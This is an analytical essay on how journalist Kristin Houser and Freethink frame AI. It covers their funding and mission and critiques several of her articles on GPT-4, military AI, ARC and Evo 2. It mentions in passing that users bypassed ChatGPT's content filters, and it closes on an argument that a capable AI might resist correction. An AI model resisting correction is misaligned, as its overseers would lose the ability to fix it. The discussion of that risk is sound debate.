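# How Kristin Houser and Freethink Frame Artificial Intelligence

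## Kristin Houser, Freethink and its stated mission

Kristin Houser is a journalist who writes about science and technology. She was a staff writer at the technology news site Futurism, then a staff writer and later managing editor at Freethink, an online publication about innovation. By 2026 she was managing editor of Big Think, a sister publication. She regularly covers artificial intelligence (AI), along with medicine, space, energy and transport. Freethink's stated editorial aim is for news to concentrate on solutions and inspire people. Through framing, that aim may affect what readers learn about AI and the harm it might do. Framing is the choice of what a story presents as the problem, the cause and the remedy, and which people it presents as worth hearing.

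Houser's 2024 Freethink feature "Port workers are at war with automation. Can they win?" illustrates why that choice matters. Her Big Think author page, *Kristin Houser*, introduces the story with an estimate that a long strike could cost the economy between $500 million and $4.5 billion a day. For readers who find the story there, this presents the strike as the problem. An estimate of how many jobs the machines would replace would have presented automation as the problem instead, though the two figures could both be accurate.

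### Career

According to the biography on Freethink's *Kristin Houser*, she wrote for Futurism and wrote several animated and live-action web series before Freethink, and her work has appeared in NBC News, Business Insider and the World Economic Forum's Agenda. The biography gives no dates for Futurism, but she was writing for Freethink by mid-2020, when it published several of her pieces on the pandemic, covering face masks, "social bubbles" and the use of organoids (miniature lab-grown organs) to study the coronavirus.

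Freethink still listed Houser as a staff writer at the end of 2024, on a countdown of that year's space stories, so her promotion to managing editor must have come later. Stephen Johnson was once Big Think's managing editor, according to the leadership list in the site's *Our Mission*, and Houser held the post by 2026. Her Big Think biography goes from Futurism to Big Think without mentioning Freethink, although the articles listed under it include many of the features in her Freethink archive. Her AI coverage on the two sites can be studied as one body of work up to the end of 2024.

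### The company and its income

Freethink began by making films for other people. In *On the Edge of Optimism with Kmele Foster*, a profile on Mission.org, co-founder Kmele Foster recalled that the company was "more of a creative agency" for its first six or seven years. The four partners decided to build their own publication only after finishing the company's first feature documentary. *Freethink Media*, an entry on the job board of the investment firm MaC Venture Capital, dates the company to 2011, which would put the change at about 2017 or 2018. The firm includes Freethink Media in its "family" of companies but does not mention a stake.

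Freethink Media, the parent company, also owned Big Think. It has since changed its name to Big Think Media, and by 2026 it listed Big Think as its only publication. Freethink Media's *Who We Are* lists three co-founders as directors: Chandler Tuttle (chairman and chief executive), Dan Hayes and Foster. Big Think Media's *Who We Are* shows that all three were still on the board in 2026. Both lists also include Nick Dunn, senior vice president for media investments at Stand Together, the philanthropic organization that the industrialist Charles Koch founded. Dunn's job title suggests that he holds an investor's seat, but neither list gives shareholdings, and a board seat is not evidence that Stand Together influences particular articles.

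A good part of Freethink's income comes from companies and foundations that pay for content, though it does not publish a breakdown. Its Creative Studio sells documentaries, expert interviews, articles, newsletters, events, corporate training and "sponsored & editorial series." Freethink promises clients that it will "seamlessly integrate our partners' messaging" into its media. Its examples include films for the drone-delivery company Zipline, the Taser maker Axon and the Templeton Foundation. It also quotes an executive at Palantir, the data-analysis company with large military contracts, who called one video a favorite of the sales team. On a separate sales page, *Tell a Story that Changes the World*, Freethink offers a guaranteed 200,000 completed views.

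"Seamlessly" is an awkward word for a news publisher to use here, because journalists ordinarily want readers to be able to tell reporting from advertising. But the word comes from sales copy, and Freethink may well label its sponsored work clearly. At least one company, the freight firm Flexport, has been both a client of Freethink's studio and the subject of an AI article in Houser's archive. In the studio's pitch, Flexport's chief executive praises a Freethink production as the firm's best recruiting tool. The article, "Flexport is using generative AI to create the 'holy grail' of shipping," appeared in late 2024. Nothing connects it to the client work, which the pitch does not date, but its readers would have good reason to want to know about the relationship.

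### The mission, and whether it describes solutions journalism

Freethink says its mission is based on the idea that "the daily news should inspire people to build a better world." It describes "most media" as "fueled by toxic politics and negativity" and says it focuses instead on solutions, including the smartest people, the biggest ideas and the most groundbreaking technology. The favorite stories it offers new readers fit this focus well. They cover hackers who look for missing people, NASA's plan for stopping an asteroid, and "biohackers" making insulin 98% cheaper, among other subjects.

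Foster explained the reasoning behind this in the Mission.org profile. He thinks people live at the best time in history because technology has given individuals an enormous capacity to change the world. He considers this the most important story of our time, finds it somewhat under-explored, and wants it told "minus the cynicism." He acknowledged that the world still has problems but said people have never been better placed to deal with them. This progress-oriented view treats technological advance as the main way to improve human life and obstacles to it as problems to solve.

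Solutions journalism is more specific, in that it reports on responses to problems and also examines the evidence for those responses and their limits. The resulting article can still be hopeful. A cheerful version of the insulin story reports that some biohackers have found a way to make the drug for a fraction of the price. For the story to count as solutions journalism, the reporter would also have to ask how anyone arrived at the 98% figure, whether a patient has yet injected the product, and what obstacles remain before pharmacies could sell insulin made in a home laboratory.

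The two-sentence mission meets only part of that definition. It promises responses but does not mention evidence or limits. It also lists sources of solutions, while the definition calls for results, and a groundbreaking technology can fail just as the smartest people can be wrong. A longer statement of values from 2025 comes closer. In it, Big Think promises to be thoughtful about hard questions, explore multiple perspectives and ask good questions even where it has no answers. These promises are compatible with checking whether a solution works, but they don't require it. The statement also says the company aims to be "the voice for those building the future," which is a strange ambition for a publication that would sometimes have to report that those people got something wrong.

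Freethink's stated mission therefore resembles solutions journalism but does not meet the definition. This finding applies only to two sentences and a page of values. Mission statements are short, and many newspapers that check their facts carefully have mottos that do not mention fact-checking. Individual Freethink articles may examine evidence and limits thoroughly, and checking whether Houser's do requires reading them.

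AI is a hard case for the mission because it can be both a solution and a problem. It is presumably one of the groundbreaking technologies in the mission statement's list, and so a solution. But people who work on AI safety, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, failure or the pursuit of goals nobody intended, also see AI as the source of the problem. Their work can still fit the mission. A test that catches dangerous behavior before a company releases a model is clearly a solution, and a Freethink writer could cover it with enthusiasm. Stories are harder to fit when the proposed remedy is to build less or more slowly, or when nobody yet has a remedy that works.

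Big Think Media described Freethink's intended readers as builders, technology enthusiasts and business leaders, giving engineers and startup founders as examples. News of what AI can do would be useful to these readers, but so would news of how it fails, since many of them will be deploying it. An editor therefore could not decide which kind of story to prefer based on the audience alone.

### The body of work

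Freethink's archive holds more than 1,800 entries by Houser, judging by its ten articles per page and the appearance of those from mid-2020 on page 181. That is about 400 a year up to the end of 2024, or more than one per working day. This pace leaves little time for long reporting, and most of the older titles read like short news items about a single study or product. From about mid-2024, the titles become broader and are often questions, such as "What will it take for smart glasses to replace smartphones?" Much of this later work belongs to Future Explored, Freethink's weekly feature series and newsletter on technologies it considers world-changing.

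The table below covers 125 titles from thirteen pages of the archive. A title "names AI" if it contains that term or the name of an AI company, product or type of model.

| Period | Titles in the sample | Titles that name AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2020 | 10 | 0 |
| 2021 | 30 | 2 |
| 2022 | 10 | 0 |
| Early 2023 | 10 | 1 |
| March 2023 | 10 | 6 |
| Spring 2024 | 20 | 6 |
| Later in 2024 | 35 | 8 |
| Total | 125 | 23 |

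The rise after 2022 is broadly real, since ChatGPT came out in November of that year and technology publications turned toward AI. But the March 2023 figure of six in ten reflects an exceptional moment. OpenAI launched GPT-4 that month, and within a few days Freethink reported on GPT-4, Microsoft's and Google's new writing tools, and General Motors' plan to put ChatGPT in cars.

The count also depends on what qualifies as a story about AI. The 35 titles from later in 2024 include seven installments of a space column, T-Minus. Of the other 28 features, eight advertise AI as their subject by naming it in the title. Including the features on robotaxis, semi-autonomous cars, port automation, data centers, the future of silicon chips and smart glasses, which probably mention AI somewhere, brings the total to 14, or half.

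Biology and medicine make up about a third of the whole sample, and space has roughly as many titles as AI does. In Freethink's *Kristin Houser* archive for one stretch of 2021, for instance, there are titles on a breath test for COVID-19, an inhaled CRISPR treatment and the limits of the human lifespan, and none on AI. Within the 23 AI titles, the largest group, eight, concerns new consumer and office products. The rest are a mixture:

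- medicine and biotechnology, including GPT-4's performance against doctors, Moderna's use of OpenAI's tools and AI-assisted IVF
- defense, including a dogfight between an AI pilot and a human one that Freethink covered in April 2024, and Silicon Valley's dealings with the Pentagon
- chips and computing power, including a supercomputer that OpenAI and Microsoft were reportedly planning at a cost of $100 billion

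Robots and work come up mostly outside the strict count, in the port story and in a 2021 Freethink item about a "hands-free" farm that would replace laborers with robots.

None of the 125 titles mentions human extinction, loss of control over AI systems, or alignment, the problem of getting those systems to pursue the goals people intend. Houser and her editors don't avoid disasters in general. In 2021, Freethink asked whether NASA was ready for an asteroid impact. In spring 2024, it ran "The threat of avian flu — and what we can do to stop it," a nearly perfect example of the house approach of following a danger with a response. Later that year, its space column covered Kessler syndrome, a chain reaction of collisions that could make orbit unusable, but the sample has no title of this kind about AI.

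Two of the 2024 titles are openly skeptical about the technology, though. Freethink published "'Model collapse' threatens to kill progress on generative AIs," about how a model's output gets worse when developers repeatedly train it on material that other models made. It also published "LLMs are a dead end to AGI, says François Chollet." Chollet is an AI researcher. LLMs, or large language models, learn from huge amounts of text to predict and produce language, and AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with the broad abilities of a human. These titles suggest that Freethink doesn't print only good news about AI, but the worry in both is that AI may stop improving.

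The absence of titles mentioning extinction, alignment or loss of control is some evidence about Houser's AI coverage, but weaker than it may seem. The 125 titles are under 7% of the archive and are clustered in time. Even if the 23 AI titles among them were a random sample of all her AI titles, finding no such mentions would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with mentions in as many as 12% of all her AI titles. In an archive this size, that could mean a few dozen articles. Titles are also a poor guide to an article's content. In many newsrooms an editor writes the headline, partly to attract clicks, and an article on the Pentagon or on Chollet could discuss serious risks for half its length without mentioning them in the title.

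### What the mission can reveal about one writer

Freethink's mission statement is weak evidence of what Houser thinks about AI. She did not sign it. The company uses the same two sentences to greet subscribers, to explain who owns Big Think and, on the page with the guaranteed views, to attract paying clients, so they are at least partly marketing. The optimism in the Mission.org profile is Foster's. A journalist may take a job at such a publication because she shares its outlook or because it is hiring science writers, and someone deeply worried about AI could write an accurate article about a new chip or a music generator without showing that worry.

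Freethink's mission is better evidence about which stories are selected. Whoever the writer is, a pitch about a promising technology is more likely to be accepted because of the mission, and the finished article is more likely to include some way forward. Even for selection, the mission supports only a loose inference, because the subjects also reflect what readers click on and what AI companies announced that week. Houser's later work as a managing editor complicates this a little, since managing editors usually have some influence over which stories run. From 2025 on, the choices at Freethink and then Big Think may therefore be partly hers. Her own articles from that period are still better evidence of her work than other people's articles published while she was an editor.

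## Houser's AI reporting up to the end of 2024

In both her short news reports and her Future Explored features, Houser is fairly careful to say whether an AI technology works yet, but she gives much less space to people who object to it.

### Short news reports

In March 2023 Houser covered the launch of GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI had just added to the paid version of ChatGPT. In the first sentence of her Freethink article *OpenAI just launched GPT-4*, she describes the upgraded chatbot as "smarter, safer, and capable of sight." Before giving any details of the new model, she explains that ChatGPT tends to "hallucinate" (produce false text that sounds factual), that people had found it fairly easy to get around the filters against violent or illegal content, and that the output sometimes repeats the biases of internet users.

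The word "safer" is based mainly on two figures from OpenAI. GPT-4 was 40% more likely than its predecessor to produce factual content and 82% less likely to respond to requests for forbidden material. Houser attributes both figures to OpenAI and notes that the old problems remain, but the figures are relative and she doesn't give the baseline rates. If the older model had answered half of all forbidden requests, an 82% cut would leave GPT-4 answering about one in eleven, which is a lot for a product with more than 100 million monthly users. If the older model had answered one in a hundred, GPT-4 would answer about one in 550.

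She is more critical of a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the model was "less biased," writing that it wasn't clear how much less or how the company had measured it. Readers would want to know the same about the other two numbers. The executives she quotes work for Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and Be My Eyes, which was building an assistant for people with visual impairments on top of GPT-4. The piece ends with OpenAI's hopes for the model and includes no outside researchers.

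In spring 2024 Houser reported on a medical study under the headline "OpenAI's GPT-4 outperforms doctors in another new study." The one-line summary in *Field*, Freethink's index of AI stories, is narrower: the model did better than junior doctors at deciding how to treat eye problems. The researchers had also tested trainee and expert eye doctors, according to the University of Birmingham's *Artificial intelligence outperforms doctors in the precise diagnosis of eye disorders*, which claims only that GPT-4 could exceed the ability of non-specialists. Someone who saw only Houser's headline might think the model had beaten the specialists too, though the university's headline is just as broad.

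Houser's report on an AI fighter pilot, from the same spring, has a more serious problem of emphasis. The US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had pitted a modified F-16 controlled by an AI against an F-16 flown by a human. In Freethink's *Watch the first AI vs. human dogfight using military jets*, Houser calls this "a huge milestone" and clearly explains the steps that led to it. In 2020, eight teams entered their AIs in simulated dogfights, and the best AI beat a human pilot 5-0. DARPA's AI first flew the real jet in December 2022. By September 2023 the team thought the AI was ready for a human opponent, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

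Houser includes several caveats. She describes the "sim-to-real gap," the tendency of an AI to do worse with a real machine than in simulation, and mentions that safety pilots were aboard but never had to take over. Near the end, under "Looking ahead," she gives the most important caveat, that the team would not disclose who won or whether it had kept score. The 5-0 result from the simulation appears twice, once as a highlighted line near the top, so a person skimming the page could easily conclude that an AI had beaten a human 5-0 in real jets.

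All five people she quotes worked for the Air Force or DARPA. Houser writes that the military must know an AI will follow the same rules of safety and ethics as its pilots before handing over control. Her evidence that it did so is a statement by the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, that the team had complied with "American norms for safe and ethical use." She doesn't explain what those norms are or who checked. She also doesn't ask whether an AI pilot should ever fire a weapon without a human decision, which is probably the first thing a critic would have asked. An account by Edwards Air Force Base says the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, in less than a year. Including this would have helped readers judge the safety claim, though it could mean either that the engineers were thorough or that the software flying the jet was still far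 from settled.

Around the same time, Freethink published Houser's reports on a new AI music generator and an upgrade to Meta's AI assistant ("here's how you can use it"). In its summary of the music story, the site says such generators lower the bar for making music, "for better or worse." Houser used the same phrase about Silicon Valley and the Pentagon a few months later. The phrase implies a possible downside, but neither passage names one.

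### Deepfakes, regulation and the warnings of 2023

Her closest confirmed article to the subject of deepfakes is a spring 2023 piece about voice cloning. Its opening survives in a repost, Lifeboat Foundation's *New voice cloning AI lets “you” speak multiple languages* (2023). Microsoft had built VALL-E, which could imitate a speaker after hearing three seconds of audio. An update, VALL-E X, needed four to ten seconds and could then produce speech in another language. The “you” in the headline is the owner of the voice, someone who would like to speak a language such as Mandarin without learning it. A scammer could use the same few seconds of audio to impersonate a stranger on the telephone. The opening presents the small sample purely as a technical advance, but this is thin evidence about the whole article because writers often leave misuse for further down.

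Two public warnings that year drew wide attention. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, asked AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the heads of the leading laboratories.

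No known article by Houser covers either warning or AI regulation, but this is weak evidence that she didn't write one. The stretch of her Freethink archive that includes the GPT-4 launch ends at about the time of the letter, too early for any reaction to it. At her usual pace, she would have published some 75 items between the letter and the extinction statement, and any of them could have covered these topics. Freethink did publish on regulation at some point. Its AI index includes an interview in which the AI skeptic Gary Marcus discusses regulatory battles, and an article on who is liable when a user's prompt leads to a copyright violation. The index has no bylines, and nothing else connects either piece to Houser.

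### The Future Explored format and the Chollet article

A Future Explored feature from 2024 usually has five parts: an imagined future, some history, an obstacle, the people working on it, and an outlook. Two of the standard headings are "Where we've been" and "Where we're going (maybe)," the second of which includes a small hedge. The imagined future seems to have been added to the format later. The voice-cloning article, also part of the series, opens instead with Microsoft's announcement, like an ordinary news story.

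Freethink's *LLMs are a dead end to AGI, says François Chollet* follows the format closely. Houser published it on August 3, 2024, according to Mind Matters' *Programmer*, a commentary on the article. The article opens in an imagined 2030, when AGI is "finally here" and people will use it to cure diseases, speed up discoveries and reduce poverty, thanks in small part to a $1 million contest held in 2024. Houser then returns to the present and becomes much more cautious, noting that experts predict AGI will arrive anywhere from 2029 to 2300, or never, and that some people think it already exists.

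The history is about how to recognize AGI. For decades many people relied on the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince a human judge that it is human. In 2014 a chatbot named Eugene Goostman "passed" by posing as a teenager, dodging questions and making jokes, but nobody thought it was very intelligent. Developers later turned to exams written for people, such as the bar exam, and to MMLU, a 2020 test of language models' knowledge across many subjects.

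A high score on such an exam may reflect memory, because an LLM's training text may well include the questions, and companies rarely disclose what they trained on. Houser gives good evidence that this matters. Researchers had found that scores could fall dramatically when they reworded the questions or used problems written after the model's training ended. Here she questions the industry's favorite measure of its own progress and explains the flaw in terms a newcomer can follow, as solutions journalism should.

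Chollet's proposed solution is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles he introduced in 2019. Each puzzle contains pairs of colored grids, an input and an output, that range from 1×1 to 30×30 cells and use up to ten colors. The test-taker studies one or two complete pairs, works out the rule that turns input into output, and applies it to a new input. A person would probably see a rule like "fill every enclosed shape with yellow" in seconds. Every task is supposed to be new to the test-taker, so memorized answers shouldn't help.

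In June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched the ARC Prize. Developers could practice on 800 public tasks. The organizers would then run each entry offline on 100 private ones, so that the questions could not leak. Winners had to make their code public, and if nobody won the $500,000 grand prize it would roll over to 2025. Houser gives these scores:

| Who or what | Share of ARC tasks |
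|---|---|
| Best AIs in the first competitions | 20% |
| Best AI by June 2024 | 34% |
| Best AI at the time of writing | 43% |
| Most humans | 84% |
| Needed for the grand prize | 85% |

An update added the 43% score two days after publication, and the article understates its importance. AIs had taken years to gain their first 14 points but gained the next nine in about two months. Chollet says in the article that ARC "has stood the test of time," but by that August it was already becoming easier for AIs.

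The "dead end" in the headline refers to LLMs in general, and the article cites three people to support the claim. Chollet says that OpenAI set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years, because it led other laboratories to stop publishing their research and drew everyone into LLM work. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, calls LLMs an off-ramp and a dead end. The article presents Altman as a third skeptic because he had said he didn't think scaling up LLMs would lead to AGI, which is a much weaker claim than the other two. A person can believe that bigger models alone won't be enough and still expect LLMs to play a large part in reaching AGI. Houser quotes nobody who defends that position, and she doesn't mention that Chollet then worked at Google, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

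A test of this claim came in December 2024, when the ARC Prize organizers reported that OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason at length before answering, had scored 75.7% on a hidden set of ARC tasks. With about 170 times as much computing, it scored 87.5%, above the human figure in Houser's article. o3 was ineligible for the grand prize, which required public code and offline testing. Chollet called the result a breakthrough but didn't consider o3 to be AGI. In March 2025, he and Knoop released a harder version of the test. Reasoning models at first scored in single digits on it, but the best had passed 50% by the end of that year. By late 2026, AI systems built around language models had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which had no known solutions to memorize.

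As a forecast about systems built on LLMs, "dead end" has held up poorly. The narrower claim that training larger models on more text would not be enough, which is roughly what Altman had said, has held up better. To get these results, developers also trained models to work through problems step by step and to try many possible solutions, an approach fairly close to the "program search" that Houser lists among the promising approaches to ARC.

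The article treats AGI as beneficial and worth reaching sooner. Houser ends by hoping that a better test will steer the industry toward models that lead to AGI "as soon as possible," along with its "world-changing benefits." The main text doesn't discuss whether AGI would be safe. It comes closest when it briefly mentions people outside the companies who are trying to prepare for AGI's arrival, but it doesn't explain what they would be preparing for.

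This omission affects the central complaint. If OpenAI delayed AGI by five to ten years, a reader who expects AGI mainly to cure diseases would regret the delay, but one who doubts that anybody yet knows how to control such a system might be glad of the extra time. The article presents only the first view. Mind Matters, a site whose publisher promotes "human exceptionalism," rejected the goal on other grounds. It used Houser's reporting to argue that AGI may be impossible in principle, because human thought includes things that no computer can compute. Mathematical proof was long a favorite example of such thought, and AI's recent results in mathematics make the argument harder to defend.

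### The Pentagon article

Around the middle of 2024, shortly before the Chollet piece, Houser wrote about military AI in Freethink's *How AI is rewriting Silicon Valley’s relationship with the Pentagon*. The article opens with a scenario set in 2035, when the US has AI throughout its armed forces. Autonomous drones, tanks and jets strengthen its defenses, "while leading (hopefully) to fewer civilian casualties and collateral damage." Houser then qualifies the scenario with "That's one future, anyway."

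These hedges go further than anything in the 2030 scene about AGI, but they cover less than they appear to. "Hopefully" applies only to the civilians, and the claim that AI weapons will improve American defenses is unqualified. The parenthesis also implies that civilian casualties might rise, though Houser never explains how. "That's one future" implies others, but she develops only one of them, in which the US moves too slowly and falls behind China. The main text doesn't include a future in which both countries deploy such weapons and the weapons fail or make a war more likely.

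Houser uses the Manhattan Project as her historical example. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that German physicists were working on an atomic bomb, American and allied scientists built one first, and the war ended. She asks what would have happened if most of the scientists had refused, and suggests that an invasion of Japan would have followed, with potentially millions of casualties. She then applies the dilemma to AI, presenting refusal as the danger. The same history could have supported the opposite view, since Leo Szilard, the physicist who helped draft Einstein's letter, organized a petition in 1945 urging the president not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering it terms of surrender.

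Houser describes two obstacles. The Defense Department is slow to adopt technology (its nuclear weapons systems used floppy disks until 2019), and many technology leaders don't want to work with it, "some for moral reasons" and others because small research contracts seldom lead to large orders. Houser returns to the contracts several times, explaining how investors could lose interest if the orders don't come. She gives the moral reasons only those four words in an article of about 1,100, and no one in the main text explains them. She could have found such reasons easily, since in 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage, and Google chose not to renew the contract.

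Houser quotes four people, all of whom want the military to have more AI:

- Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told Congress that AI is "China's Apollo project."
- Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, called it dangerous that the best technology companies "refuse to work with the military."
- Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, described Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years that would be "attritable," or cheap enough to lose in combat.
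- Trae Stephens, another Anduril founder, explained to Freethink why startups were coming round to defense work, and he has the last word.

Three of the four had a commercial interest in the policy they recommended. An attentive reader can work this out, because Houser identifies their companies and lists Anduril's contracts, including one worth up to $1 billion for defenses against drones. But she presents the contracts as signs of a trend rather than as a reason to discount what Luckey and Stephens say.

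Some of the claims also needed checking. Luckey made his complaint in 2023, after Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle had all joined a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion in December 2022. Houser states that the US military had been investing less in AI than China but gives no figure for either country, though she reports that American military spending on AI nearly tripled between 2022 and 2023.

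In the article, Houser mostly warns about the dangers of having too little AI: Chinese investment, enemy drones that can find American troops and direct weapons at them almost instantly, and a Pentagon that can't turn prototypes into equipment. She doesn't mention the risk that a system will mistake a civilian for a soldier, or discuss who would be responsible if it did. She comes closest to the case for restraint when she writes that slow adoption "might not be an issue" if every nation were leaving AI out of its military, but she then moves on to China's weapons program.

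Her outlook is more guarded than her sources'. She writes that it "remains to be seen" whether the Pentagon can turn its new access to talent into working systems, and that Silicon Valley could lose interest again. So far it hasn't. *Killer robots are on the horizon*, a Washington Post story (Duncan, 2026), describes Foundation, a San Francisco startup building humanlike robots to carry weapons. In May 2026 the company released footage of one loading a mortar. Duncan writes that the robot moves gingerly, but the company's founder, Sankaet Pathak, already envisions a future of autonomous weapons.

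## From Freethink to Big Think, 2025 and 2026

Houser wrote far less in 2025, around the time she became managing editor. Her Freethink archive lists six features from the February launch of the biology model Evo 2 to August 1, whereas she had once averaged more than one item per working day. Four of the six are about AI, covering programming, household robots, Evo 2 and "virtual cells."

### Learning to code

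Freethink's *Has AI made “learn to code” obsolete?*, from mid-2025, opens with a scenario set in 2027, in which the reader has just built a complex website for a client, alone and in one week. The job would once have taken a team of engineers months. Houser then cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics projection that the number of computer programmers would fall by 10% in the decade to 2033, a loss of over 13,000 jobs, and reports that the number of recent computer science graduates out of work had already risen.

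Houser asks whether learning to code is still worthwhile and interviews one person about it, Thomas Dohmke, then chief executive of GitHub. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, sells Copilot, which she calls the world's most popular AI coding assistant.

Dohmke thinks "learn to code" is still good advice, but that it will come to mean "learn to prompt," which schools could teach from an early age. He expects millions of people to make small apps for themselves, for instance to plan a trip to Paris. Professionals who know code in detail will still have work, he says, but on harder problems, much as programmers did after punch cards.

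Houser doesn't fully accept the comparison. She points out that earlier programmers had years or decades to retrain, and that AI is automating deployment and maintenance along with coding. She also warns that beginners will find it harder to enter the field. This is the main harm in the article, but she quotes no beginners about it and gives Dohmke the last word. His answer applies mostly to people who already have jobs, since a graduate who can't get a first one may never reach the "bigger, more complex challenges" he predicts.

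The opening scene makes the problem look larger than the interview does. If the old team had four engineers and needed three months, the website took about 50 weeks of labor, and now it takes one week. For the same number of people to stay employed, clients would have to order about 50 times as many websites, or the engineers would have to find other work. Dohmke expects them to find it, and he may be right, but the article doesn't estimate how much new work there will be, which an economist could have helped with.

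An economist might also have pointed out that the 10% figure covers only "computer programmers," a narrow category in the Bureau's statistics. The Bureau projected growth of about 17% over the same decade for the much larger group that includes software developers, and leaving this out made the official outlook seem worse than it was.

TechRadar's *Forget AI, children still need to learn how to code* reports that Dohmke made a similar case on a podcast, saying schools should teach coding as they teach physics or geography. His company depends on people continuing to write software. That doesn't make him wrong, but it is a good reason to have interviewed someone else too.

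Houser cites a forecast by Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that AI would write 95% of the company's code by 2030. She also quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might write essentially all of it within a year. Amodei's timetable was too fast for the industry as a whole, but by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

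The evidence on jobs supports Houser's caveat better than Dohmke's reassurance. In August 2025 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment among American software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while older developers had fared much better. Higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring may explain part of the fall. Dohmke left GitHub in 2025 to start something new, according to GitHub's *Thomas Dohmke*.

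### Biology and household robots

Houser's main source on Evo 2, Patrick Hsu, has less to sell, since he heads the Arc Institute, a nonprofit that gives the model away. But Nvidia, which sells AI chips, helped build it, and Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* says training took several months on more than 2,000 Nvidia processors.

Evo 2 learned from the DNA of nearly 130,000 species, roughly as a language model learns from text. It can estimate whether a mutation is harmful and can write new DNA sequences. Houser describes its performance carefully in Freethink's *Arc Institute’s new AI can read and write the code of life*. Its predictions about mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, matched results based on laboratory experiments 90% of the time. It was only second best at predicting the effects of mutations in the parts of DNA that carry instructions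 for proteins. When the team used it to generate whole genomes, the short mitochondrial genome contained all the expected genes, but the bacterial and yeast sequences were less realistic.

She doesn't mention that somebody might use such a model to design a dangerous virus. Her one source from outside the project, the synthetic biologist Sudarshan Pinglay, already uses Evo 2 and hopes its successors will "break the shackles of evolution." To prevent misuse, the developers left human pathogens out of the training data and added safeguards to the model's responses, according to Particle News' *Evo 2, an Open DNA Foundation Model, Debuts in Nature*.

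The omission is odd for a publication that looks for solutions, because this was one, and its limits were worth examining. Anyone can download Evo 2, so a person with enough skill might train it further on the missing genomes. The concern became more concrete in September 2025, when researchers at Arc and Stanford reported using Evo models to design working viruses. These viruses infect bacteria and are no danger to people, but they show that AI can design a complete, working viral genome.

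Freethink's *AI's next frontier* is about virtual cells, AI models that predict how a living cell will respond to a drug or a genetic change. Of the six people Houser quotes, three work for the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI), Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan's philanthropy, and a fourth collaborates with it. The other two are David Burke, Arc's chief technology officer, and a Stanford scientist whose remarks date from 2012. CZI and Arc both build virtual cell models, but the article doesn't present either as selling them.

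The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI) listed the article in its own newsroom as *AI's Next Frontier* (2025). By 2026, Big Think listed CZI among its partner institutions. Big Think doesn't say when the partnership began or whether it involved payment. Nothing suggests that CZI influenced the article, but readers would still want to know about the partnership.

The article mentions no harms, but its account of the technology's limits is among the best in Houser's AI work. Burke says that predictions by Arc's model, STATE, are 40% to 60% accurate, depending on the type of change. He is aiming for 75%, which he explains is about how often different laboratories' own data agree. Houser also reports that the models need much more data and that nobody knows how far they can improve.

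The developers identified all of these limits themselves, and an outsider might have been harsher. In a 2024 preprint, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders found that several earlier AI models predicted the effects of genetic changes no better than very simple formulas. They didn't test STATE, which came later, but a reporter could have asked Burke whether it outperformed such formulas.

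Freethink's AI index summarizes the feature "Humanoid helpers are now entering our homes" by saying that the startup 1X Technologies is "now sending" humanoids into homes to do chores and provide companionship. 1X makes the robot and stands to profit from it. According to a news story reposted by Human Progress, the company hoped to reach more than 100 homes by the end of the year, a fairly small number. By November 2025, 1X was asking $20,000 for the robot, which *Is the Tech Really Ready For a Home Android* (2025) describes as "sort of" autonomous.

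The qualification matters because people would at first control the robots remotely. James Vincent explained on Science Friday that companies hope to use the data from this stage to train an AI to take over, and that nobody knows whether this will work. He also raised concerns about privacy and about safety, since a heavy robot could fall on a pet. Freethink's summary leaves all of this out, though it is only one sentence long.

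### What other Freethink writers said about AI risk

In 2025, Freethink published articles about existential risk, the risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control of its future. The two that deal with it most directly, neither of them by Houser, are skeptical of the people who warn about it.

Freethink's *The AI vibe shift* is a first-person essay by Rohit Krishnan, who writes the newsletter Strange Loop Canon. He recalls that in 2023 many people feared a slightly better AI would improve itself repeatedly until nobody could control it. Governments considered special rules for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. Developers have since passed the supposed danger line of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations without catastrophe. Companies that adopted AI ran into the usual organizational inertia, and Krishnan writes that the technology was beginning to feel "like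 regular IT."

Krishnan gives several reasons to expect this to continue. People adjust to new technology at human speed, adding AI to a problem doesn't automatically solve it, and energy, materials and coordination limit any growth. Engineers also make technology safe as they build it, because nobody would drive a car that sometimes exploded. He also notes that in 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann worried that humanity might not survive its own technology. Seventy years later, the world is richer and, by Krishnan's account, loses fewer people to war. Krishnan concedes that none of this proves the future will be safe.

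Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares offer the best reply to the car comparison in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers made cars safe by studying crashes, which was possible because each crash left plenty of people alive to learn from it. If an AI became capable enough to resist correction, its makers might not get a second attempt. On this view, years of experience with harmless, weaker models would reveal little about the first dangerous one. The market is also a poor safeguard when the harm falls on people who never bought the product.

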